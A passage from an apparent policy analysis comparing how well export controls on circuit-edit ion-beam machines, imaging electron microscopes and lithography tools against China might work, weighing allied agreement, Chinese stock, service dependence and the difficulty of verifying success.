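| Allied agreement | Yes, since 2019 | Partial and late | No matching controls yet | Only for chip-mapping models |
| Small stock in China | Yes, none | No, several hundred | Perhaps, if only a few dozen suit 5 nm chips | No, about 3,400 bought since 2018 |
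| Constant need for the maker's service | Not applicable | Yes, about every six months | Partly, owners can stockpile ion sources | Mostly no |

Imaging SEMs score badly on almost every condition, and circuit-edit FIBs score better. Circuit-edit FIBs score lowest on allied agreement, but governments can change that, and the small sums involved might make agreement possible. The Chinese stock is harder to judge because the figure of a few dozen is a guess, and the stock will grow as long as sales continue. If it turned out to be several hundred, circuit-edit FIBs would be much more like DUV machines, and their users would need the maker less.

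These comparisons rest on very few cases, and the two lithography controls involve the same company and the same buyers. The comparisons also lack a control group, such as a similar country that faced no export controls. Historians and lobbyists tend to remember the spectacular cases, so controls that quietly worked or failed are probably missing.

The chip controls also have a different aim, which is to limit how many chips a country can make. Analysts can check this by taking apart Huawei's products and estimating its output. A control on ion-beam machines would aim to make it harder for a state laboratory to open governed chips. Nobody outside the laboratory would see this happen, so the government that imposed the control might not learn for years whether it had worked.
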